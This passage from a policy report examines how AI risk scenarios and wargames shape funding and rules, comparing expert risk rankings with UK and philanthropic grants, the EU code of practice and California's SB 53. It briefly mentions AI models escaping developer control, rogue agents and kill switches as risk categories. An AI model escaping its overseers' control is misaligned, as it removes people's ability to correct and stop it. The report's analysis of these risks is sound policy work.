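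The game was designed to resemble a race, so the fact that teams raced is a weak finding. Other results are more informative because the rules didn't require them. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Conflict over Taiwan was common but didn't usually settle the outcome, and interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it. Even these results depend on the facilitators, who decided on the spot what each action achieved.

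Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, who led them through a structured discussion of their experiences. The facilitators also shared lessons between games, so their accounts aren't independent. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory or on reports to clients for others. Participants weren't typical, since in at least 25 games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

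The paper does contain one unusual kind of evidence, the change in its facilitators' own opinions. After nearly four years of games, they were much more concerned about the consequences of an AI race, particularly a war between countries that feared each other's AI. They were also more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. The games may not have caused these changes, because ChatGPT came out halfway through that period and AI researchers who had never played also changed their minds about many things.

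### Measuring what players take away

Reports like these can't show how much an exercise changes its players. Smith and colleagues relied on notetakers, whose records RAND analysts later searched for common themes. The facilitator asked players at the end to look back at their first decisions, but the researchers describe no survey before the exercise and no comparison group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate evaluation of Intelligence Rising's participants, but it had not yet been published when their paper appeared in 2024.

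Surveying officials before and after an exercise would help, but a comparison group is also needed to show what the exercise adds to simply reading about the threat. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that officials give cyberdefence 30% of an imaginary AI safety budget before an exercise and 45% afterwards, while similar officials who read a ten-page briefing on the same threat instead go from 30% to 42%. The exercise would then have raised the figure by only three percentage points more than the briefing did. Organisers could assign officials to the two groups at random and survey them again six months later, when departments are writing their budgets.

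Smith and colleagues at RAND want to repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or in a version where the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing these games with the original should show whether investing in either capability changes players' decisions, which would help anyone choosing between the two. It wouldn't show whether playing the game leads anyone to invest.

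The European officials talked about using the imaginary crisis as an opportunity, because it brought attention, resources and political will that they could put into lasting preparations. They expected a crisis to release funds that ordinary warnings had not. The US health department's bioterrorism budget grew this way after the attacks of 2001.

### AI 2027's readers

*AI 2027* reached a more powerful audience than most exercises do. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

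Vance's interview shows that a senior politician paid attention to *AI 2027*, which is more than most reports on AI achieve. It doesn't show that he changed his mind, since concern about China was already central to the administration's AI policy, and it is even weaker evidence that the government spent money differently. Reagan's question about *WarGames* was followed by a directive. Showing that *AI 2027* affected funding would require evidence that a reader gave an instruction and that the instruction changed a budget, but the interview shows only that Vance read it.

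Some critics thought people were taking one storyline too seriously. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long attack on the story's forecasting model and complained that people were making life decisions based on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues had called the story one of many possible futures from the start, and had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Yet in November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that when they published the story, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

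A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can differ a lot from their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of that year, and the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. A scenario has to be set in some year, and a writer who picks the most likely one can easily leave readers thinking the writer is confident about it.

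The story's date looks more plausible now than it did when they wrote the note. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast rests on more than attachment to their own story. Still, a correct date would lend little support to the theft of the model or the committee's decision, and readers may give those parts of the story too much credit because of it.

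### The case for being concrete

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a detailed story because claims about the future, such as the forecast that AI will be "transformative", are often too vague to check. A story that describes which kind of system will do which work in which month can turn out wrong in many ways, and readers can point to the step they don't believe.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that many proposals sound sensible in the abstract, but their flaws show when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. To test a proposal that countries develop AGI together and democratically, for example, a writer has to decide which countries join, who controls the computers, and what happens when one member suspects another of running a secret project. If the writer can't think of believable answers, the proposal probably needs more work.

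In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present their own recommendation as a story. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan the least bad one it knows of, and says it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia.

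Testing a plan with a scenario avoids much of the trouble with judging probability, because a story can show that the plan has no answer to cheating even if readers think the story unlikely. Scenarios are better at finding a plan's faults than at showing that it would work. One believable story in which the plan fails is enough to reveal a weakness, but the plan may succeed in a story only because the author had the right people cooperate. A plan's supporters are also the people most likely to write the story. *AI 2040* would be a harder test if someone who expected the plan to fail had written the Chinese government's part.

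This kind of scrutiny could be especially useful for diffuse risks, because it doesn't need a crisis. A writer could follow a proposed tax on AI profits through ten annual budgets, asking each year who pays, who has moved abroad and what the government now depends on. The story would be dull, but it could show where the proposal fails.

### Companies rehearsing for a catastrophe

AI companies run exercises of their own. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its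 teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The rehearsals cover politics as much as damage. The planners expected the public to turn against AI and Democrats to try to shut it down quickly. According to Curi, the work focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. We can infer little from this about how much the companies spend on preventing one, since separate teams could be doing that work.

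In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that AI scenario exercises follow an old pattern. Americans have held exercises about ruinous cyberattacks since the 1990s, and Lawson argues that these tend to treat disaster as inevitable and to serve the interests of whoever stages them. News organisations then report the exercises as though they were evidence of the threat. In a scenario from a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that in the 2026 war with Iran, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

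Lawson accepts that planning for emergencies is worthwhile. One badly wrong scenario doesn't make the next one wrong, and attackers in 1996 had no AI agents. Curi describes a recent case in which one hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea. That is serious, but far less severe than cutting off a country's water. Lawson is right that the rehearsals add nothing to the evidence, because they show what executives believe without showing outsiders the reasons.

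Members of Congress are also hearing about cyberattacks from other sources. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran for members of two House committees. The members played the American government, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Because members of Congress vote on budgets and write laws, a lopsided selection of scenarios could matter more here than in an exercise for analysts.

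If a large cyberattack happens, Congress may well turn to existing ideas. Curi mentions a bill that would require a kill switch for advanced AI systems. It has support from both parties and some companies, although experts doubt that anyone could turn all of these systems off. A switch might help to stop a swarm of rogue agents, but it would be much less useful to a country that had spent ten years handing its tax offices, courts and hospitals over to the AI systems it would need to switch off.

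## Which AI risks get money and rules, and which experts rank highest

If scenarios steer institutions towards risks that people can picture as incidents, those risks should get more money and rules than their danger justifies. Testing this requires measuring how dangerous each risk is, how much people spend on it and which rules mention it. Expert surveys give a rough idea of the danger, and laws and company policies are public. Spending is harder to measure because funders usually describe a grant by its recipient or project, not by the risk it is meant to reduce.

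### How experts rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

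For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was within five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, and a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies did nothing new about AI risks. They then answered again, assuming that everyone made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last figure, for false information, comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article about the study.

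| Risk | Kind | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Mostly event | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Diffuse | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Event | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Diffuse | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
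| False information | Diffuse | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

The second column is this report's judgement, based on the definitions used by Saeri and colleagues, who did not divide the risks into events and diffuse harms. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skill at hacking and designing weapons, but also at persuasion and political strategy. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, so it could still lead to an incident.

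The order of the five means little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap. Three largely diffuse risks scored about as high as weapons and cyberattacks, which matters more than the order. The mix was similar when all the experts answered a simpler question, choosing up to three risks that worried them most. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation, and 22.1% disinformation and surveillance. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Choosing three at random would give each risk 12.5%.

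### What counted as a catastrophe

The study did not require the harm to come from one incident. A panellist quoted by PPC Land pointed out that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm. By the same reasoning, two million people losing $50,000 each would be a $100 billion catastrophe.

Even the cyberattack figure may include harm that accumulates gradually. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophe threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If AI-assisted crime cost $20 billion a year for five years, an expert could reasonably call the total catastrophic without expecting any single large attack.

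The threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds, because a risk could count as catastrophic on financial loss alone. Experts considered ten kinds of harm and used the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that helped run the study. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding up the figures for different risks, because the risks overlap.

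Most experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralisation and only 34 in environmental harm. Someone who has spent years studying a risk may be unusually worried about it. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone saw the whole list.

The expert ranking could help show whether funding favors risks that are easy to picture, but it may have the same bias. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found the severity thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic ones. The five-year limit also leaves out most of the damage from harms that take decades. Both would push diffuse risks down the list, which makes their high scores more striking. However, the label "false information" could cover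 almost any harm that follows from a mistaken belief, and this breadth may have raised its score.

### What British grants pay for

In this section, a grant counts as spending on event risks if its description or recipient clearly points to an attack, a weapon or an accident. It counts as spending on diffuse risks if they clearly point to a harm that builds up over time, such as job losses or declining trust. A grant that could help against either kind of risk stays unsorted.

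The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, has run three relevant programmes. The largest is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as its developers intend. The institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Some of the money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

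The Systemic Safety Grants are meant to help society cope with widespread use of AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited proposals on subjects including misinformation, changes to the labour market, critical infrastructure and AI agents. The institute chose 20 projects to receive up to £200,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* puts the initial funding at £4 million, out of a planned £8.5 million. A third programme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives cyberattacks and AI misuse as examples of subjects the fund covers.

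Responsible AI UK, a separate research programme, focuses more on social and economic questions. In January 2026, it announced 11 projects on subjects including AI skills, sustainability, and the costs and benefits of using AI (RAI UK, 2026). Together, the projects share nearly £200,000, less than half the average size of a single Alignment Project grant.

| Programme | Money | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
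| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | Could be either |
| Systemic Safety Grants, first phase | £4 million | Mixed |
| Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 per project | Mostly event |
| Responsible AI UK, January 2026 round | Nearly £200,000 | Mostly diffuse |

The way alignment research is counted almost entirely determines whether these figures show a tilt. If all of it counts as spending on event risks, and the systemic grants are split evenly between the two kinds of risk, about 93% of the money in the three rows with totals goes to event risks. If alignment research is assigned to neither kind, the remaining £4.2 million divides almost equally between them.

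Alignment research could help prevent an event, such as a rogue AI agent attacking a power grid. It could also make the systems that gradually take over office work more reliable. But it would do little about power centralisation, because an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly makes the owner more powerful.

### What the large philanthropies pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It lists 226 grants for 2025, totaling roughly $400 million, in its fund for advanced AI and a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. It also makes unpublished grants, so the actual total is uncertain.

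Most of the descriptions in a run of 25 grants that Open Philanthropy listed under its old name, several of them dated 2025, don't make clear what kind of risk the grant addresses. The 24 grants with a published amount total $27.9 million. Only two grants clearly concern an event risk, both to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and totalling about $56,000, or 0.2% of the $27.9 million. None clearly concerns a diffuse risk.

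A looser rule still leaves about three-quarters of the money unclassified. Event spending rises to 11% if it includes two grants for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, and diffuse spending is 13% if it includes a $3.6 million grant to MIT for research on AI's "trends and impacts". The rest mostly supports research groups, training programmes and policy organisations that could work on either kind of risk. The sample is small and may not represent the rest of the list, but it does show that grant titles aren't enough to determine how this funder splits its money.

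The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. An estimated $29 million of that was for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity. These figures come from sorting the organisations by cause, not by the AI risk each one addresses, so the AI figure could include research on controlling AI agents, a campaign for liability laws or work on power centralisation.

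Funders plan to spend more on AI risks, and some of the money is for diffuse harms. Coefficient Giving expects to spend around $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026. Its plans include biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and it has a separate programme on economic impact. Any growth in that programme will not show up in a count limited to "AI safety".

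### What the European code names

Rules are easier to compare because they have to say what they cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help them comply with EU law, has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
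- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The first and third are event risks. Loss of control could be sudden or gradual, and manipulation could mean one stolen election or years of slowly shifting opinion.

Developers must also look for other serious risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a broader list that includes risks to fundamental rights, societal well-being and democratic processes. A diffuse risk can therefore be assessed only if the developer thinks of it and takes it seriously. This makes it much like "all other problems" in the fault-tree experiments, where people gave the unnamed causes too little weight.

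According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, early drafts also listed violations of fundamental rights. This suggests that the drafters considered a more diffuse harm and decided not to include it among the specified risks. They may have found it too hard to test for, or given way to objections.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) points out that the chapter also applies to AI models, not to the systems people build with them. A developer can test whether its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, but it can't easily test how wages will change after 10,000 employers build the model into their software.

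### California's single incident

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, excludes diffuse harm much more clearly. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things:

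- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Job losses fail every part of this test because they don't come from one incident, lost wages are not damage to property, and replacing a worker is not on the list. Power centralisation fails for similar reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage either.

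The single-incident rule can even exclude crimes. If an AI agent stole $1,000 from each of two million people in separate scams, the victims would lose $2 billion, but a court might decide that no single incident caused the loss.

A legislator could defend the definition on practical grounds. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines require a date of discovery, which a developer could give for an escaped model but not for citizens' loss of influence over their government.

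The definition could still affect what officials learn. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report, so under the law officials will gather evidence about event risks but almost none about slow harms. The law also requires an annual review of some of its definitions, such as which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of "catastrophic risk".

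### Company policies and other laws

AI companies publish their own safety frameworks, describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 laws, policies and declarations on how well they cover different risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific requirements with enforcement.

| Risks | Average of all 21 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
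|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Effects on people and society | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's framework scored 2.0 on security and conflict. One person scored these documents and someone else might rate them differently, but small disagreements would not close the large gap between security and economic risks in the company frameworks.

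The average scores are less consistent with a tilt towards events. Governance and institutions, which includes the concentration of AI development in a few companies, scored higher than security and conflict. Information risks, which are mostly diffuse, averaged 0.62, compared with 0.48 for operational and infrastructure risks, which are mostly events.

A larger collection of documents fits it even less well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts about 1,000 governance documents by the same 24 risks as the Delphi study. The most widely covered risks include security flaws in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Weapons and cyberattacks are not in the top five. The five least covered risks include power centralisation and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

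Lawmakers therefore seem to write most about familiar problems with computers, whether or not those problems occur as distinct incidents. However, an AI model sorted the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose it after comparing five models with human reviewers on only six documents. Most of the 1,000 documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law.

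The tilt is clearest in rules written for the most advanced AI. The European code, which lists four risks, and California's law both cover weapons, cyberattacks and most of the dangerous capabilities that worried the Delphi panel. Neither mentions competitive dynamics or power centralisation, and they cover false information only where it overlaps with manipulation.

### Other explanations for the tilt

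Scenarios are only one possible reason for the pattern. Real attacks are better evidence than imagined ones, and the incidents of 2026 might explain an increase in spending during 2026 or 2027. They can't explain the rules, because the EU finished its code in July 2025 and SB 53 became law that September. Lawmakers in 2025 had some evidence of AI-assisted attacks, but the public tracker of AI hacking incidents lists more than twice as many attacks for 2026 as for 2025.

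Event risks may also be easier to measure. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives a similar explanation, arguing that rules follow what institutions already know how to do. AI companies already test models for dangerous abilities, so a regulator can ask them to publish the results. Dealing with job losses would require labour ministries, schools and benefit systems to work together. This explains the company frameworks well, but it does not justify the priorities, because a risk that is hard to measure can still be large.

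The tilt toward event risks could be correct if they were also much easier to reduce. In the two-risk budget model, a funder should spend nothing on a risk if money does almost nothing to reduce it. The Delphi answers only weakly support this argument. Pragmatic efforts cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43%, from power centralisation by 39% and from competitive dynamics by 58%. The estimate for environmental harm fell by only 29%, from 17% without new efforts to 12% with them, according to PPC Land. Diffuse risks therefore include both the largest and the smallest of these reductions.

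Those percentages can't settle the question, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague and didn't ask about costs. An expert thinking about competitive dynamics might have imagined a treaty between the United States and China, which no charity could buy, while one thinking about cyberattacks might have imagined better software, which a charity could pay for.

Mandates explain some of the British spending. The Systemic Safety Grants, which cover misinformation and jobs, began when the UK AI Security Institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, after the name change, and is for research within the institute's remit. A security institute can be expected to fund work on cyberattacks, but scenarios could have influenced the ministers who chose to create one.

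Company interests may have affected the rules. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* points out that no company is likely to write binding rules about its own market power. The committee's analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Later changes also excluded losses in share value. A narrow definition of catastrophe could result from bargaining, even if every legislator could easily imagine slower harms.

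Governments may also address diffuse harms through work they wouldn't normally call AI safety. A competition authority that investigates an AI company is working on power centralisation, and a labour ministry that retrains office workers is working on unemployment. Government retraining programmes can easily cost more than every British grant in the table, so a full count might show no tilt, or a tilt in the other direction. But existing programmes may not suit the new problem. A retraining scheme designed for workers from closed factories could do little for people whose whole profession AI has taken over.

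### What data would settle it

Funders could start by adopting a common classification of grants. They could record which risks each grant is meant to reduce and roughly how much of the money goes to each, with "general" allowed as an answer. Governments could do the same for relevant work in labour, competition and energy departments. These records would show whether funding is tilted toward some risks, but not why.

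Funders would also have to publish information about the applications they rejected. If a fund received 200 good proposals on event risks and 20 on diffuse ones, and accepted a tenth of each, it would support 20 projects on event risks and two on diffuse risks without preferring either. The difference would come from researchers submitting fewer proposals on diffuse risks, and the fund could respond by paying people to develop them. The mix of applications matters less for Coefficient Giving, which usually finds grants through its own research, so its staff's view of what is important has more influence.

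Researchers could separate the effect of scenarios from the effects of measurability and mandates by comparing event risks with one another. An AI-designed virus and a market crash caused by AI trading would both be incidents with a clear date, and government bodies already handle both kinds of emergency. If two such risks got similar expert ratings but the one with more scenario exercises attracted much more money, measurability would be a less convincing explanation for the difference. Scenario writers may choose subjects that already have money, though, so researchers would also need to check which came first. RAND ran its 26 games on economic disruption between April 2025 and May 2026. If funding for that subject rose afterwards, with no similar rise for comparable risks, that would suggest the games helped.

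An experiment would give a clearer answer. A foundation could ask its grant reviewers to divide an imaginary $10 million among five risks. Every reviewer would get the same estimates of each risk's probability and expected losses, and the same evidence about what money can achieve. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would also read a detailed scenario about one of the risks. If they gave that risk more money than the other half did, measurability, mandates and recent incidents could not explain the difference, because these would be the same for both groups.

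MIT's researchers plan to examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses match the experts' level of concern. That should improve the comparison of risks with policies. It will be less useful for tracking money, because a company can write at length about a risk while assigning almost no staff to it.

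## Methods that make plans depend less on one scenario

Better grant records would take years to build. In the meantime, institutions can change how they use scenarios so that their budgets depend less on which one officials happened to read. Most of the available methods come from military planning and insurance, where people also have to set aside money for events that have never happened.

### Choosing a set of scenarios

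The simplest change is to use several scenarios instead of one. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) describes how Peter Schwartz and others at the oil company Shell were recommending this in the early 1980s, and how the Pentagon later tested its forces against combinations of scenarios. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, considers this good practice, but he also quotes RAND analysts who called the choice of any small number of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary".

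Planners can make the choice of scenarios less arbitrary by first listing how AI harms differ, such as in cause, speed and number of actors. If each of these has three possible values, there are 27 combinations, but three scenarios are enough to include every value once.

| Cause | Speed | Actors | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Days | One group | Criminals use an AI agent to shut down a water company |
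| Malfunction | Months | A few companies | A flaw in a popular model corrupts lending decisions at several banks |
| Competition | Years | Thousands of organisations | Public bodies hand decisions to AI until citizens can no longer contest them |

The only slow harm in this set is also the only one not caused by an attack or an error, so readers could conclude that slow harms never have a culprit. Nine well-chosen scenarios would include every pair of values. One would describe a slow, deliberate harm, such as a ruling party using AI for years to weaken its opponents.

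The drawback of writing several scenarios is the staff time it takes. If one scenario takes 30 working days to write and review, three take 90 days and nine take 270, which is more than one person works in a year. Katharine Hammond gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry much the same reason for not writing several pandemic scenarios. One-page versions would take less time, but all of them should be equally short, because readers may think the most detailed one is the most likely.

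Readers given several scenarios can still fixate on one, usually the most alarming. A department could ask officials to list what they would buy under each scenario before discussing any, which would make purchases that appear on only one list easy to spot. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI budget. Tetlock found that considering several scenarios can make experts' probability estimates worse, so a set of scenarios is safer for finding gaps in a plan than for forecasting.

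No set of scenarios covers every harm, so the budget also needs a line for harms that no scenario describes. Planners should set the amount before they divide the rest of the money, make one official responsible for it and agree on what would justify spending it. Their first estimate will probably be too low, as the mechanics' estimates for "all other problems" were in the fault-tree experiment.

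The reserve is also easy for ministers to cut when budgets are tight, because nobody can say which disaster would follow. Spending part of it immediately, on research into neglected risks or on staff who can move between emergencies, would produce some visible results.

### Testing options across many futures

Planners can also start from the things they might buy. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) describes capability-based planning, in which planners look for capabilities that suit a wide range of circumstances and fit a limited budget. They list the jobs they may have to do, estimate how well they could do each one under varied conditions, and compare packages of capabilities that cost the same.

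American armoured vehicles show why it could help to test a plan against many scenarios. According to Danzig, the Pentagon designed them to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Abrams tank burned a lot of fuel in places where fuel was hard to deliver, and roadside bombs were a serious danger, especially to troop carriers. A designer who had asked how the vehicles would perform in ten different wars might have noticed both problems.

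The Pentagon announced its move to capability-based planning in 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* explains that planners began to ask how an adversary might fight, instead of who the adversary would be or what exact scenario would occur. This is broader than planning for one war, but it still assumes an adversary. Planning for AI risks that kept this assumption would cover cyberattacks and stolen models but miss a gradual loss of human influence.

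Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, adds a more systematic test. Analysts use a computer to see how each option performs in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which an option does badly, change the option to deal with them, and run the test again. Danzig reports that the software can generate from hundreds to millions of futures, and that RAND's analysts would rather include some implausible ones than leave out something that matters.

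One way to compare the options is by regret, which measures how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same future:

regret = loss with this option − lowest loss with any option.

Planners who want to avoid a bad mistake choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. The next table shows made-up losses, with the regret in brackets. "Public institutions" means paying for officials who can check AI decisions and take over from the systems that make them.

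| Option | Cyberattack | Engineered virus | Rogue agents | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 20 (0) | 60 (25) | 30 (0) | 90 (40) |
| Emergency response | 30 (10) | 35 (0) | 35 (5) | 90 (40) |
| Public institutions | 45 (25) | 55 (20) | 50 (20) | 50 (0) |

If the planners consider only the three event risks, emergency response is the best choice because its largest regret is 10, compared with 25 for each of the others. Once they add the diffuse risk, the largest regret for emergency response rises to 40, and public institutions become the best choice with 25.

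The planners changed their minds without anyone estimating how likely the fourth future was. That is useful when nobody knows, but it also means that a campaigner could change the decision by adding a terrible and very improbable future. The choice also depends on the decision rule. If the planners instead average the losses equally across all four futures, emergency response still has the lowest average loss, at 47.5 compared with 50 for both alternatives.

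Planners can check how much the missing probability matters. Let p be the probability of the gradual future, and divide the rest equally among the other three. Emergency response then has an expected loss of 33.3(1 − p) + 90p, while public institutions have an expected loss of 50 whatever p is. The two losses are equal when p is about 0.29. Planners who are confident that p is well below 0.29 can choose emergency response without settling on an exact figure.

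They can also look for a better option, such as splitting the money between emergency response and public institutions. This might give losses of 35, 42, 40 and 62, because the first money spent on anything tends to do the most good. The largest regret would then be only 15. Finding a mixture like this often helps more than choosing correctly among the original options.

The weak point is that someone has to estimate every loss in the table. Engineers can model how a power grid fails, but no one can reliably model what happens to a country whose citizens gradually lose influence over it, even by running a million versions of the model.

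### Preparing for predictions to fail

Danzig doubts that better scenarios will ever be enough, because planners will keep needing to predict more than they can. Timing is particularly hard to predict. For decades, Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war, yet bond prices barely moved in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which suggests that even investors did not expect war that summer.

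He therefore recommends five ways to prepare for being wrong. Governments should make most decisions faster, while leaving some details until late in a project. They should have factories that can switch products, and prefer equipment that works in many situations. They should buy more things meant to last only a few years. And they should support competing designs, even if this looks wasteful, because one may suit a situation nobody predicted.

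One of his examples is systems for detecting a biological attack, which search the air for a short list of known pathogens, although an attacker can modify a pathogen or create a new one. For vaccines, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a production method that can be adapted to different viruses, and showed that the method could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. An AI regulator that tests models for a fixed list of dangerous abilities faces the same problem as the detection systems, and could similarly pay for a team that can design a new test in a few weeks.

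Danzig's case for a faster buying process is less convincing, because speed doesn't help much if the people in charge don't want the product. He points out that the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. These bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths in Iraq from mid-2005 to early 2008, and the main types were known by 2005 at the latest. But a study he cites blamed the delay on resistance within the armed services, whose leaders saw little use for the vehicles after a war they hoped would be short.

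A quick response also depends on somebody noticing the need. Two years of deaths weren't enough to get armoured vehicles bought promptly, so a slow decline in citizens' influence is unlikely to trigger a quick response. Some remedies are also slow to build. A factory can switch to a new vaccine in weeks, but a tax office that has lost its experienced staff can't train replacements that fast. For diffuse risks, flexibility may mostly mean keeping things that would be hard to get back, such as people who know how to do the work without AI.

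### Attaching numbers to stories

A scenario can show what to prepare for without showing how much to spend. Touzet and colleagues propose that AI developers work out the steps that lead to a harm and, in the same exercise, estimate its probability and the damage it would cause. In one version, independent experts would audit the result, and regulators would compare it with a preset limit before approving a model. Policymakers would have to choose the limit, since it depends on how much risk a society will accept.

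The steps matter because the estimates often depend on one another, and published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this. For example, a model might have two safeguards against helping a hacker, each of which fails 10% of the time. Both fail at once 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both. A regulator that allows a combined failure rate of up to 2% would approve the model only in the first case.

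Touzet and colleagues also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers have trouble giving such guarantees because they can't fully explain how their systems work.
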